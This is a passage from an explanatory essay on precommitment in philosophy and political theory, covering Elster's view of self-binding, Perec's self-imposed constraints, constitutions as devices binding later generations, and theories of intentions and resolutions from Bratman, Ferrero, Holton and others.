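Elster treated constraints mainly as a means to a better work, and held that originality has "no intrinsic relation to aesthetic value". *The Creation of Art* (Gaut and Livingston 2003) introduces a reply by the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, who draws on the idea that a work of art is an achievement and that its originality can be part of the achievement. If so, inventing a rule can add to a work's value directly. *La Disparition* supports Levinson's view, since a reader who never noticed the missing letter would miss much of what Perec had done.

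Elster's defenders and critics are each right about some works. His defenders can point to an argument by Bruce Vermazen, who imagined a series of portraits by Frans Hals in his mature style and held that the first is no better as a painting for having come first. Some rules also help the artist without the audience noticing them. George Benjamin's *A Lullaby for Lalit*, for solo violin, is a strict canon, but Benjamin disguised the second voice so well that it is hard to hear as a separate voice. The rule gave him a starting point and a texture he would probably not have found otherwise.

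Osborne (2011), in *Rationality, choice and modernism*, argues that Elster's preference for classical over modernist art does not follow from his theory, which applies almost as well to modernist art as to classical art. The examples of Perec and Ligeti support this, since both chose strict constraints and then worked within them.

When following a rule is part of the achievement, the rule becomes harder to drop as the work goes on. Perec wrote his novel *La Disparition* without the letter e. Dropping the rule on the first page would have lost him an hour's work, but after two hundred pages a single e would have spoiled the feat. No device bound him to the rule at the start, but the pages he wrote gave him a strong reason to keep it.

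## Constitutions: binding people who go on making decisions

Perec kept his own rule for one novel, but people who write a constitution make rules for others, who may live two centuries later and who go on passing laws, judging cases and fighting elections under those rules. A constitution is a country's highest law. It sets out who may make other laws, often lists rights that those laws must respect, and is usually much harder to change.

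The political theorist Stephen Holmes opens *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy* (1988) with the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe's question of why a nation whose laws rest on the consent of the governed would commit itself to an old agreement designed to be difficult to change. Many writers have answered that the nation is binding itself as Ulysses did. The economist Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk.

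### Elster's suggestion and its withdrawal

In 1979 Elster applied this idea to elections. He thought that voters who decided every issue themselves, or who could dismiss their representatives at any time, would keep changing course. Rothwell quotes an old joke that a man who left Athens for three months would not recognise the city when he returned because of all the new laws. When elections are held at fixed intervals, a voter who is furious about a new tax can't remove the government until the next election, and by then she may have calmed down. Elster suggested that periodic elections could be seen as "the electorate's method of binding itself". But politicians are tempted to pass unpopular measures early in their term and popular ones just before the vote. The economist Assar Lindbeck had proposed holding elections at random intervals, and Elster thought this might bind both voters and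 politicians.

In 2000 Elster withdrew his suggestion that voters had adopted fixed terms to bind themselves: "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." Fixed terms may well calm voters, but that doesn't show that voters adopted them for that reason. By Elster's own definition, self-binding has to be deliberate, so a lucky effect doesn't qualify, just as forgetting one's cigarettes doesn't.

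His other reasons concern constitutions in general. The historian Jens Arup Seip, his friend and mentor, had told him that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark, but by 2000 he thought it more accurate than the idea that framers chiefly bind themselves. For example, delegates who expect to be in the minority in the next parliament have an obvious motive for protecting minorities, and those protections restrain their opponents.

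Constitutions also bind people who were not yet born. Thomas Jefferson thought that each generation could govern itself as it pleased, but that its constitution should expire with it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a way around this objection by arguing that a political community's acts belong to all its members, including those who voted against them, just as a team's defeat is also the defeat of a player who made no difference to the result. The comparison is less convincing across generations, because most citizens never chose to join their community, whereas a new club member who takes on the club's debts could have declined to join. Rothwell replies that people can have commitments they never chose. That may be true, but people with such commitments are not binding themselves, which was Elster's subject.

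Elster also came to think that a society lacks the kind of division that makes self-binding sensible for a person. One part of a person can plan for the long term and restrain the impulsive parts. Society, as he put it, has "neither an ego nor an id". It is divided into groups, and none of them has an inherent claim to speak for the general interest.

Finally, he argued that nothing outside society can hold it to its rules. A drinker can give his keys to a friend and a saver can give her money to a bank, but a nation has hardly any outside party that could restrain it in this way. Elster allowed for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, but they can only make a country worse off for breaking a commitment. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), by the philosopher János Kis, discusses a proposal to let international human rights courts strike down national laws. The same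 limit would apply there, since a government could still defy the court and accept the consequences.

This last reason is weaker than the others, because in 1979 Elster had counted attaching a penalty to an act as a way of binding oneself. Rothwell applies that earlier view to governments. A government can break its commitment, as the smoker with the sarcastic friends can, but its citizens, allies and trading partners will treat the breach as serious. The commitment binds the government only as long as they react this way. James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, warned that written limits on power were mere "parchment barriers" unless something stronger backed them.

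### What the rules leave open

If a constitution guarantees equal treatment in public employment, a city council cannot reserve fire service jobs for men. It can still decide how many firefighters to hire, what to pay them, which skills to test, and whether to run a fire service at all. The guarantee rules out some laws and leaves the council to choose among the rest.

Somebody must also decide what the guarantee means. Suppose every applicant takes the same strength test, which 60 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women pass. If equality means the same procedure for everybody, the test is fair. If it means an equal chance in practice, the test may be unlawful unless the job requires that much strength. Rothwell uses these two ideas of equality to explain a long dispute among lawyers in an earlier thesis, *The Constitution of Theseus* (2017). Originalists hold that judges must apply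 the idea the framers had in mind, while supporters of a "living tree" reading let the meaning develop through later decisions.

Precommitment matters more to originalists, because judges have more to decide if they may revise the meaning of a rule. But an originalist judge still has to work out what people long ago would have thought about a test they never saw. In *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review*, Waluchow (2006) argues that both defenders and critics of bills of rights wrongly assume that a constitution has to be a fixed point of precommitment. He proposes treating it as something that can adapt.

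The third open question is whether to keep the rule. Under Canada's general formula, an amendment needs the approval of both houses of the federal parliament and of the legislatures of at least two-thirds of the provinces (seven of the ten), which together must have at least half of the total provincial population. Any four provinces can block a change, including the four Atlantic provinces, which have only about 7 percent of the population. Ontario and Quebec can also block one because together they have more than half the population. Amending the constitution is hard but feasible, and the formula leaves the decision to people whose interests differ from the proposer's.

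Canada's constitution also has a "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature pass a law in spite of certain rights. The legislature must declare this openly, and the declaration lapses after five years unless renewed. In Elster's terms, this is closer to the smoker's talkative friends than to the ropes, because the legislature can still override the right but can't do so quietly.

### Emergencies and panics

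Elster observed that framers who try to keep a constitution from becoming a "suicide pact" may find that it no longer works as a "suicide prevention device". Without exceptions like this one, a rule could prevent a government from saving the country. But if the rule is easy to suspend, a frightened government will suspend it when people most need its protection.

Suppose a constitution forbids detention without trial unless 90 percent of parliament votes for it. If 95 percent of members would vote for detention during an invasion but only 85 percent during a baseless spy scare, the rule permits detention in the invasion and prevents it in the scare. But people caught up in a scare usually believe the danger is real. If 95 percent would also vote for detention during the scare, any threshold would either permit it in both cases or prevent it in both.

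Jeremy Waldron, the best-known critic of comparing constitutions to Ulysses, argues that outbreaks of hysteria are short, so a delaying procedure could deal with them while leaving the final decision to an ordinary majority. If detention needs two votes a month apart, for example, a two-week scare will be over before the second vote. But a country can't wait a month to respond to an invasion. A delay therefore works only for decisions that can safely wait, which probably include most changes to the law but not the emergencies Elster had in mind.

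The bank in Mindanao handled this problem by asking for a hospital bill before it released a client's savings early. It could do this because it did not need the money itself. But the judges and legislators who decide whether a national emergency is real may be as frightened as everyone else.

### The friend with the car keys

Waldron set out his case in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and *Law and Disagreement* (1999). In one example, a drinker gives his car keys to a friend at the start of a party and asks her not to return them at midnight. Elster's definition of binding oneself requires some causal process in the outside world. Waldron doubts that the friend is one, because the arrangement works through her judgement and her decision at midnight, so the drinker does not fully control it in advance. His objection is not that she might be unreliable, since a machine might be too.

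In a case Waldron considers, the drinker's infant child falls ill during the party, and everyone else there is drunk or has no licence. A box with a timer would keep the keys until morning regardless. A friend holding the keys has to decide whether the drinker's instruction covers a sick child, so the decision is partly hers whether or not she gives them back.

Rothwell replies that the drinker asked for somebody to hold the keys, not for a perfect moral judge. If the friend refuses and the child has to wait, the precommitment has turned out badly, but it was still a precommitment. She also thinks it odd to complain that the drinker lacks control at midnight, since the drinker handed over the keys in order to lose it.

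This answers the complaint about control better than the one about judgement. The drinker wanted to lose the power to drive drunk, but he didn't necessarily want to let his friend decide what counts as drunk, or as an emergency. That matters little at a party, where the two of them mostly agree on what the words mean, but it matters much more when a constitution gives judges a word like "equality" and the public disagrees about its meaning. Kis puts Waldron's point in terms of Ulysses's crew. Ulysses gave his men precise instructions, so they acted almost as extensions of his body, but judges apply abstract principles, which they have to interpret.

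Kis accepts this difference but points out that Waldron's argument would also count against government by an elected assembly, which Waldron regards as a form of self-government. Elected representatives also act on their own convictions and not on the voters' instructions. Rousseau was at least consistent, since he held that a people living under laws made by representatives is in servitude. If representation is compatible with self-government, judges can't be incompatible with it merely because they act on independent judgement.

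The crew also has to use judgement. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer the answer is fairly easy, because Ulysses told them when his orders would stop counting and they can see the island. At the start of the chapter on constitutions in his own book of the same title, Elster quotes Spinoza's version for kings. In it, ministers who refuse an unlawful command are obeying the king completely, because the fundamental laws are his permanent decrees. The ministers can also tell which orders to follow, by comparing each command with the law.

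Politics sometimes offers a test as clear as the Sirens' island for when to distrust an order. The University of Oxford's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* page, which announces the talk behind Pelc's essay, gives the example of governments that print money ahead of an election. The election date is known, so officials can tell when to be suspicious of an order to print money. But often the later majority has thought about the question calmly and reached a different answer. Waldron insists that such good-faith disagreement is a permanent part of politics, and that nothing makes the framers' majority more authentic than today's. In that case both majorities are like Peter when he is sober, and there is no reason to prefer the earlier opinion to the later one.

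### Two ways of being bound

Some of the confusion about whether constitutions bind comes from the word "bind". Scott Shapiro separates causal binding from normative binding. A wheel clamp binds a driver causally because it stops her car from moving. A no-parking sign binds her normatively because she ought not to park there, even though the sign doesn't physically stop her. Either kind of binding can exist without the other. A clamp fitted by a thief would still hold the car, and the sign still applies when no warden is about.

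Constitutions bind mainly in the normative sense, by making some laws invalid and some orders unlawful. Elster's account is about causes, specifically whether an act at one time makes a certain decision more likely later. To get from "parliament may not do this" to "parliament is less likely to do this", he needs a link, and the obvious one is that people accept the rule and act on it. Shapiro has argued that accepting a rule can make breaking it infeasible for the person who accepts it, which would make the link very strong.

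A constitution may bind later decisions even when enforcing it depends on people's judgement. Suppose a minister wants to jail a newspaper editor, and the constitution forbids it. A judge has to be willing to declare the order unlawful, and the police have to be willing to obey the judge. If each does so nine times in ten, the editor stays free 81 percent of the time. Without the rule, the minister would always have succeeded, so the rule makes the decision much less likely to take effect, even though nothing physically restrains the minister.

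The same reasoning applies to the friend with the keys. Her decision is a cause of the drinker's staying off the road, and he deliberately brought it about by giving her the keys. Waldron is right that she is not a mechanism, but Elster's account requires only a cause outside the drinker's head. Relying on a person does, however, make the binding depend on her reasons. If she stops believing that the drinker should stay off the road, or if the police stop believing in the constitution, the causal binding ends, although the rule still applies to everybody.

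### Rules that make it possible to decide

Holmes's defense of constitutions does not depend on anyone's weakness. He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrain speakers but also enable them to speak. A crowd can't pass a law until it has settled what counts as passing one. Holmes argued that framers who make the procedure hard to change help later generations act together.

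A small example shows why the procedure has to stay fixed. A town has money for one project, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | School | Road | Clinic |
| Farmers | Road | Clinic | School |
| Pensioners | Clinic | School | Road |

Suppose the town votes on two projects at a time, with the winner facing the third, and everyone votes for the one they prefer. If the first vote is between the school and the road, the school wins and then loses to the clinic. But the parents and the farmers both prefer the road to the clinic, and they can get it by starting with the clinic and the school. The parents and the pensioners can then get the school by starting with the road and the clinic. If a majority can change the order of voting whenever it likes, some majority can always overturn the result. Kis argues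 more generally that people who dislike a decision can always challenge it by asking for a different procedure.

Waldron argues that a community does not precommit itself by settling on a procedure. It makes what he calls a "pre-decision", which excludes no particular law, since any law the procedure produces is valid. Ulysses, by contrast, wanted to prevent one particular act.

Whether a procedure restricts anyone's options depends on what you compare it with. Elster requires at least one option to disappear. The town could make any of three changes.

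| Change | What the town gains | What the town loses |
|---|---|---|
| From no agreed procedure to majority voting in a fixed order | The ability to decide as a town | Nothing it could do as a town before |
| From majority voting to a two-thirds rule | Protection for large minorities | Projects with more than half but less than two-thirds support |
| From an order of voting that a majority can change to one that only two-thirds can change | Decisions that last | Changing the order by a bare majority |

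The grammar comparison fits only the first change. English grammar does not stop anyone from making a statement out of "mat the on sat", because without grammar those words would state nothing anyway. But Perec's ban on the letter e removed sentences that French already allowed, and a two-thirds rule likewise removes decisions the town could otherwise have made. Making the order of voting hard to change also removes an option, so it counts as a precommitment by Elster's condition, even though it leaves every project possible. Holmes's argument needs both the first change and the third, and Waldron's answer works against the first but not the third.

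Rules about how to argue fall between procedures and bans. Schweber (2009), in *Constitutional Language and the Possibility of Binding Commitments*, holds that a constitution commits later generations to using its language when they discuss constitutional questions. In the fire service case, either side can win, but both have to argue about what equality requires, and neither can simply reply that equality doesn't matter.

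Kis goes further and argues that a people can have good reason to bind itself to procedures that restrict its options, even if everybody in every generation is rational. Some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions. A people that adopts a better procedure rules out decisions that only a worse one would have allowed, without knowing in advance which decisions those are.

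His main example is the choice between government by referendum and government by representatives. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet seems to favour referendums. If each voter is even slightly more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, the majority of a large enough electorate is almost certain to be right. With a million voters, the majority is practically always right if each voter is right 51 percent of the time, and practically always wrong if each is right 49 percent of the time. Kis thinks that voters can easily be wrong more often than right, because a single vote in a million hardly ever changes the result, so they have little reason to study complicated questions, and their mistakes may lean the same way. Representatives have more influence and are paid to study these questions. An assembly of 101 members who are each right 60 percent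 of the time would reach the correct decision about 98 percent of the time.

These percentages are only illustrations, and an assembly whose members share a prejudice would do much worse. Kis also has to explain how citizens can stay in charge of representatives whom they cannot instruct, and he looks for another form of control to replace Ulysses's precise orders. If he is right, citizens who adopt representative government have a reason unrelated to temptation for giving up the option of settling each law themselves, and the assembly they elect still has to decide every law.

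## Deciding in advance to walk past a bar

A guest who decides to eat no more cashews but leaves the bowl on the table has only his decision to keep him from eating more, whereas judges, police officers and political opponents help to hold a country to its constitution.

Verbeek's office worker Ulysses, whose way home takes him past the Sirens bar, can be in the same position. He is tired and would rather have dinner and a good night's sleep, but he knows that his friends at the bar will call him over. This time, instead of going to a lecture to avoid them, he decides before he reaches the bar to wave, tell them he will see them another night and keep walking.

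A man's earlier decision to walk past a bar doesn't change the circumstances he faces when he gets there. The bar is open, the beer costs the same, and he hasn't left a deposit with a friend that he would lose by going in. Yet if he does walk past, most people would find that sensible, and would probably mention his decision if they had to explain it.

### What he expects at the door

Verbeek points out that deciding in advance may serve no purpose. If Ulysses expects to still prefer going home when his friends call, he can turn them down then.

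He might instead expect to be weak, meaning he would go in while still thinking it better to go home. A decision is unlikely to help with that, because it only gives him another judgement to ignore. He would do better to take a different street.

Verbeek considers a Ulysses who expects to think clearly at the door of the bar and to prefer going in. By the usual theory of choice, he should go in, since that is what he will then want most. Strotz would have agreed, because he saw no reason to obey a plan merely because it was once the best. Verbeek wants a single account of why it makes sense to decide to go home, why it makes sense to walk past the bar, and how the decision helps to justify walking past.

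### Could a decision close the bar?

Elster thought that steeling oneself usually has very little effect, so he would advise this Ulysses to use a device, such as a route home with no bar on it. Ulysses would get to dinner on time, but he would walk home because there was no bar to enter, and his decision would only have changed his route.

Scott Shapiro, the legal philosopher who separated causal from normative binding, gives the decision much more power. As Verbeek reports his view, a genuine decision removes the rejected option. Once Ulysses has decided, going home is his only option, and his new liking for the bar is an idle wish. This view fits the usual theory of choice, because a person with one option cannot choose a better one. It also explains why the decision matters and why Ulysses gets home.

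Verbeek replies that such a power would cure weakness of will, since anyone who genuinely decided to stop smoking would then be unable to smoke. The theory also leaves no room for blame. If Ulysses decides to go home but spends the night in the bar, we would normally call him inconsistent. On Shapiro's view, we would have to conclude that he never really decided and so was not inconsistent. Verbeek's main complaint is that Shapiro explains why Ulysses cannot enter the bar, when the question was why he should not.

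Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, borrows a milder view from Shapiro's work on rules. On this view, a person who has accepted a rule is still able to break it but cannot bring herself to want to. Accepting the rule may have kept the reasons against it out of her mind, or left her unable to resist the pressure to follow it. Ulysses could walk through the door if he chose to, but he could not choose to. This is easier to believe, and the effect could be strong in some people and weak in others, so it need not work for everybody. But it does not answer Verbeek's complaint, because being unable to think about the attractions of a bar is not a reason to stay out of it.

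A decision that worked like a device would hardly be a decision. The philosopher Howard Sobel suggested that a woman who wants to be sure of not answering the door could handcuff herself to the stove, or do the same sort of thing "all in her head". Mintoff objects that someone in this state would not *intend* to leave the door alone. A woman in handcuffs may long to open the door and pull at the chain, and she cannot free herself by realising that she has made a mistake. Being chained up also doesn't lead her to plan further steps, whereas a woman who intends not to answer might turn off the hall light so that nobody knocks.

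### A plan in four parts

In the theory of planning that the philosopher Michael Bratman has developed since the 1980s, a decision to walk past a bar can affect what a person does even though they could still go in. Bratman argues that people have little time, incomplete information and imperfect powers of reasoning, so they settle some questions before they have to act. A plan, or intention, is a settled decision about later action that guides further thinking. Verbeek uses this theory to explain Ulysses and sets out what a plan has to be like to help.

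Plans are *partial*. Ulysses has decided to go home, but not which tram to take or whether to buy bread on the way. He settles the important question while he has time to think and leaves the small ones until he knows more.

Plans also have layers. The plan to attend the conference contains a plan for getting there, and buying a train ticket makes sense only as part of the larger plan. A person can change a lower layer and keep the one above it. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, gives the example of a student who continues with a law degree but switches from criminal law to the law of torts. She may have excellent reasons to switch, in which case refusing would be stubborn.

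A plan *filters* options. Once Ulysses decides to go home for dinner, he has to work out how to get there, and he can rule out options that would make him late. Suppose it is 6.15 and dinner is at 7. Walking takes 25 minutes, the tram takes 15, and stopping for bread adds 10 to either. An evening at the bar with his friends takes at least two hours. All of these options are feasible, because he is able to do any of them, but the plan rules out the bar and leaves four admissible options: walking or taking the tram, with or without stopping for bread. He can still compare those four.

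Finally, plans are *stable*. Ulysses does not reopen the question every few steps. Normally he doesn't have to resist reopening it, because he regards the matter as closed and thinks about something else. New information can give him a reason to think again, for instance if Penelope rings to say that she is eating out. But his friends' shouting is not new information, since he expected when he decided that they would shout and that it would make him want to go in.

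Verbeek goes further and argues that even a surprise need not make someone reconsider. Suppose Ulysses did not know that his friends would be at the bar. When they call, he has to answer at once and could easily make a mistake, which gives him a reason to keep to his decision.

Unlike a rope, the filter leaves a person able to break the plan, though doing so without good reason is a mistake. The Ulysses of the *Odyssey* could not make that mistake once his men had tied him up. For a related reason, Bratman thinks that Ulysses at the mast manages himself successfully but does not govern himself while the Sirens are singing. The ropes determine what he does, and his own view of what matters has no effect. The office worker who walks past the bar is still in charge of their own actions at the door.

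### Trusting the earlier judgement

A plan that stops someone from reconsidering is useful only if their earlier thinking was good. Verbeek asks why Ulysses, once he is at the door, should act on the preference he had in the street when he now prefers something else. He answers that Ulysses has already taken the later preference into account. Ulysses gives it some weight but not all, because he doubts that his judgement will be as good with his friends calling and only a moment to reply. He may be wrong, and an evening at the Sirens might be better for him, but as far as he can tell in the street, it would not be.

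Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, who is eleven, finds girls disgusting and has noticed that older boys do not. Mark expects to change his mind too, but it would be silly of him to decide now to avoid girls for life. By sixteen, what is good for him will have changed, and he has no reason to think his judgement will be clouded.

A person who expects that what is good for him will change should wait to decide. If he expects to judge badly because he is rushed, he should decide in advance. If he expects to be unable to act even on a good decision, he should use a precommitment device.

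### A reason to leave other reasons out

Verbeek still has to explain how the decision enters Ulysses's thinking at the door. It could count as one more reason to go home. Suppose that at that moment his friends' company counts for 5 and the beer for 3, while dinner counts for 4 and sleep for 2. The bar then leads 8 to 6. If having decided to go home counts for 1, the bar still wins 8 to 7, and it wins by more if two more friends turn up.

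The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. An exclusionary reason removes those other reasons from consideration instead of outweighing them. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that a decision normally gives a person both a reason to do what she decided and an exclusionary reason to disregard everything else. On this account, Ulysses at the door of the bar considers only that he has decided to go home, and not the company or the beer, however many friends turn up.

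Ferrero sees this as a division of labour between a person's earlier and later selves. Ulysses thinks the matter through in the street and relies on the result at the door, as he might rely on a sum he worked out that morning. He is entitled to do this only if he was thinking properly in the street, he is not in a better position to decide at the door, and the decision still expresses what he cares about. He must also have good grounds to expect that he would reach the same conclusion if he thought it through again in conditions as good as those in the street.

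He may know very well that he would decide to go in once he was at the door with his friends shouting, but the comparison is with what he would conclude if he were as calm as before. Raz mentioned this sort of evidence as one of several things that might give a decision its force, and Ferrero makes it the essential one.

An exclusionary reason can therefore fail without anything outweighing it. If Ulysses remembers that he made his decision in a sulk because a friend had forgotten his birthday, he can set it aside and think afresh. New facts do not always reopen the question. Suppose he knew when he decided that he could not find out who would be at the bar. He settled the question despite that gap, so discovering an old friend there reopens it only if he is now better placed, all in all, to decide.

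A decision protects him much less than a rope would, because it binds him only while what he cares about stays the same. If the call of his friends merely muddles him, the decision stands. If he has come to care more about friendship than about punctual dinners, the decision no longer reflects what he cares about, and Ferrero would have him reconsider. A rope or a locked account holds in both cases, which helps someone who fears a change in his own values, as Elster's preference-change cases suggest, but hurts someone whose new values are better.

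Ferrero prefers decisions to devices here because a device changes the choice by adding something irrelevant to it. A man who acts on his decision to go home still goes for the sake of dinner and sleep, even though he does not go through those reasons again, whereas a man who goes home to save his deposit does not. Ferrero adds that this is true of a decision only if the man remains willing to reopen the matter when there is reasonable doubt, because accepting whatever he once decided without question would make him an instrument of his past self.

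### Resolute choice

On Ferrero's account, a person may stick to a decision only when he expects calm reflection would support it. Edward McClennen defended the bolder idea of resolute choice, on which it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was the best plan to adopt. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when one believes it conflicts with one's present preferences.

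Comparing resoluteness with Strotz's consistent planning shows the gain most easily. Suppose that in the street Ulysses values getting home by the short way at 10, getting home by a detour that avoids the bar at 7, and an evening in the bar at 4. The consistent planner predicts that he will go into the bar if he takes the short way, which would leave him with 4, so he takes the detour and gets 7. The resolute Ulysses takes the short way, walks past the bar and gets 10, which is 3 more than he would get by precommitting. Andreou concludes that if rational people can be resolute, using a precommitment device may be "needlessly roundabout", and that people may need devices only to make up for being irrationally irresolute.

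That exception may cover many people. More than half of those who took John's binding savings account in the Philippines defaulted despite a penalty, and a theory of what rational people can do would not have helped them save. But commitment devices have a similar weakness, as Andreou notes, because a procrastinator can put off arranging the device as easily as she puts off the work.

A resolute person also needs to know when to abandon a plan. Mintoff discusses a test from the philosopher David Gauthier, using the example of an offer of $30 now to anyone who agrees to mow a lawn for the next ten weeks. Suppose you would pay $20 to avoid the mowing. Once you have the money, you would be $20 better off not mowing. But Gauthier's test compares mowing with never having agreed, and it supports mowing because that leaves you $10 ahead. If wet weather makes the mowing so unpleasant that you would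 pay $40 to avoid it, keeping the agreement leaves you $10 worse off than refusing it would have, and the test no longer supports mowing.

McClennen thought of resolute choice as carrying out a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman replies that a bargain needs two parties who can respond to each other. When Ulysses reaches the bar, the earlier self who made the decision is no longer there to see whether he keeps his side or to respond if he doesn't. The comparison with a bargain is therefore not enough to explain why the later self should comply.

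### Resolutions

The philosopher Richard Holton answers that the later self should not reconsider the decision, because temptation often works by corrupting a person's judgement. Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* explains that this happens because people tend to adjust what they value to what they expect themselves to do. If Ulysses starts to suspect that he will go into the bar, he is likely to conclude that an evening with friends is just what he needs, since otherwise he would have to think himself a fool.

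Once he is in that state, careful weighing won't help him, because his judgment is itself distorted. Holton therefore recommends a resolution, which consists of an intention to do something and a further intention not to let the first one give way. In his example, a man who needs exercise resolves to run every morning. On Saturday the alarm goes off, his bed is warm, and he could start next weekend. He gets up without reconsidering, on the thought that he has resolved to run. For Holton, willpower is the effort of refusing to reconsider. He thinks the man is rational to get up even though, if the man did reconsider, he would sensibly conclude from how things then seemed to him that he should stay in bed.

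An ordinary plan might not have got him up. Alonso (2024) argues in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* that an intention with no reasons behind it gives way to almost any good reason to do something else. A man idly doodling in a café stops when a neighbour he likes comes in. If he cannot stand the neighbour, he may keep doodling to avoid him, and he will then ask his wife to wait when she suggests leaving. He now has a reason to doodle that he has accepted as stronger than some others. Ulysses's decision rests on reasons from the start, so on Alonso's view it should be firmer than a whim.

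Holton's method and Alonso's may conflict in practice. Alonso's doodler holds out because he has a good reason in mind, whereas Holton's runner succeeds by not reconsidering his reasons, which he would weigh badly in a warm bed. Which method works better probably depends on whether the person's judgement is still sound when temptation arrives.

### Home for dinner, or not through that door

Ulysses could decide only that he will be home for dinner at 7, or he could also decide how he will get there, by walking down this street and waving without going into the bar.

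His plan for the end, being home in time for dinner, rules out the bar only if he also believes that going in would make him late. At 6.15 he might tell himself that one quick beer takes twenty minutes and the tram another fifteen, so he would be home by 6.50. He is still planning around dinner, but the bar is an option again. If a quick beer with these friends has never taken less than an hour, he will break his plan without having reconsidered it.

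Schwenkler argues that Bratman and Holton overlooked this kind of failure. In his example, he decides one morning to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He gets coffee, reads a chapter of a new book, revises a paragraph, asks a colleague for advice and tidies his bibliography. About twenty minutes before class, he has written one paragraph and a footnote. He cannot identify the moment when he went wrong. Refusing to reconsider would not have helped, because he never gave up his decision to write and each activity could have been part of writing.

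The same thing happens to someone who decides before going out not to drink too much, because no single drink is too much.

A plan that fixes the means removes some of this slack. The rule "Do not go in" doesn't depend on an estimate of how long a beer takes, and Ulysses can hardly break it without noticing. Psychologists have tested plans like this, which specify a moment and an act. Schwenkler agrees that these rules often help and suggests several for his own mornings, such as opening the document when he arrives, leaving email alone and taking only ten minutes for coffee.

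He gives two reasons for not relying on rules. First, nobody can list every way of wasting a morning, so a person who obeys all the rules can still stare out of the window. Second, rules can get in the way of their purpose. A writer who may not leave his chair until he has a full draft could rush it, or miss the conversation that would have solved his problem. If Penelope rings to say that dinner is at 9, a Ulysses who planned only to be home for dinner can have his beer without breaking his plan, but one who planned not to enter the bar has to reconsider first or miss a harmless hour with his friends.

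A plan that fixes the means guards against self-serving estimates, while one that fixes only the end leaves room to respond to what happens. Schwenkler thinks that no set of rules removes the need for judgement and that a person must also be able to see what he is really doing.

### A reason out of nothing?

If Ulysses has a reason to go home because he decided to, he seems to have created that reason by an act of will. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with someone who decides to attend a conference and buys a non-refundable ticket. Buying the ticket changes that person's situation, and perhaps his reasons. But Ulysses would have a new and decisive reason to go home an instant after deciding, before anything else had changed. If that were possible, people could justify foolish acts simply by deciding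 on them.

John Broome, a philosopher who works on rationality, tries to avoid the problem by denying that the decision to go home is a reason to go home. On his view, the decision requires Ulysses either to go home or to give it up. Ulysses would be inconsistent if he went into the bar while still intending to go home, but he could restore consistency either way, so the decision does not show that going home is right.

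Broome's proposal stops bootstrapping but does little to bind Ulysses to his decision. If he may drop the decision whenever he likes, he can satisfy the requirement at the door by changing his mind. Broome answers that dropping a decision takes a deliberate act, and that without one people normally carry out their intentions. Ferrero objects that the decision would then work like a lit fuse, which burns on unless someone puts it out, and so would cause the walk home without guiding it.

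The philosopher Govert den Hartogh compares a decision with a doctor's orders. A patient takes antibiotics because the doctor prescribed them, but the prescription has authority only because the doctor knows better what will cure her. Likewise, Ulysses's decision has authority at the door only because he was better placed to judge in the street. The decision is evidence of the merits that going home already had, and adds no new ones. Ferrero replies to the worry in a similar way, arguing that the decision stands in for the earlier assessment and loses its force if that assessment was bad.

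Verbeek accepts this for Ulysses but thinks that decisions do sometimes create reasons. In an example he borrows from the economist Peter Diamond, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. The coin comes up tails. Fairness now gives her a strong reason to give the treat to Jane, although before her decision she had no more reason to favour Jane than Peter. Broome replied that the treat is Jane's because Peter would have had it on heads. Verbeek answers that this is true only because of what the mother decided.

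He is right about the mother, but her reason depends on a procedure that treats two children fairly. Ulysses is on his own and has no one else to treat unfairly. The example shows that a decision can sometimes create a reason, but Ulysses does not need his decision to do so, because Den Hartogh's account already gives him what he needs, provided that his judgement in the street really was better.

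### Keeping to a plan one would now reject

Even so, it is odd for a man to stand outside a bar, believe he would be better off inside, and walk on. He appears to be acting against his own judgement, which is the usual description of weakness.

Verbeek and Holton reply that a rule for when to think again should be judged by how it works over many occasions. Suppose Ulysses passes the bar on 100 evenings. It is really better to go home on 90 of them and to go in on the other 10. His friends call every time, and at the door going in always looks better.

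| What he does at the door | Evenings on which he chooses wrongly |
|---|---|
| Thinks again every time, and goes in | 90 |
| Never thinks again | 10 |
| Thinks again only on signs he did not expect, which appear on 8 of the 10 exceptional evenings | 2 |

Never reconsidering is far better than always reconsidering, but the last rule is better than either. It also matches Bratman's idea of a plan, which resists reconsideration unless there is new information. The figures are based on the assumption that his judgement at the door is very poor. If the bar looked better only on the evenings when it really was, reconsidering would never mislead him, and he would be worse off if he refused to do it. So the case for stable plans is strongest for people who know from experience that they decide badly under pressure.

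This answers the objection as long as Ulysses does not reconsider. It is less convincing once he has reconsidered and still prefers the bar, because he can no longer appeal to a policy of not reconsidering. Bratman suggested in some of his work that someone in this position could consider how he will feel later. For example, a pianist who enjoys wine at dinner knows that it spoils his playing and that by the end of the evening he would regret drinking it. Schwenkler doubts that this always helps, because people in the grip of temptation are often confident that they will have no regrets, and are sometimes right. Verbeek adds that expected regret already gives Ulysses a reason not to go in when he reaches the door, so it does not explain what deciding in advance contributes.

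In his 2017 paper, Bratman describes someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that by evening she will think it better to have several. Whether she stops at one and acts against her judgment at the time, or drinks more and abandons her plan, she seems to fall short of governing her own life. Bratman proposes that she may also care about governing her life over time. If she cares enough, this concern and her earlier resolve can together change what she thinks best at the party, so she can have one drink without acting against her judgment.

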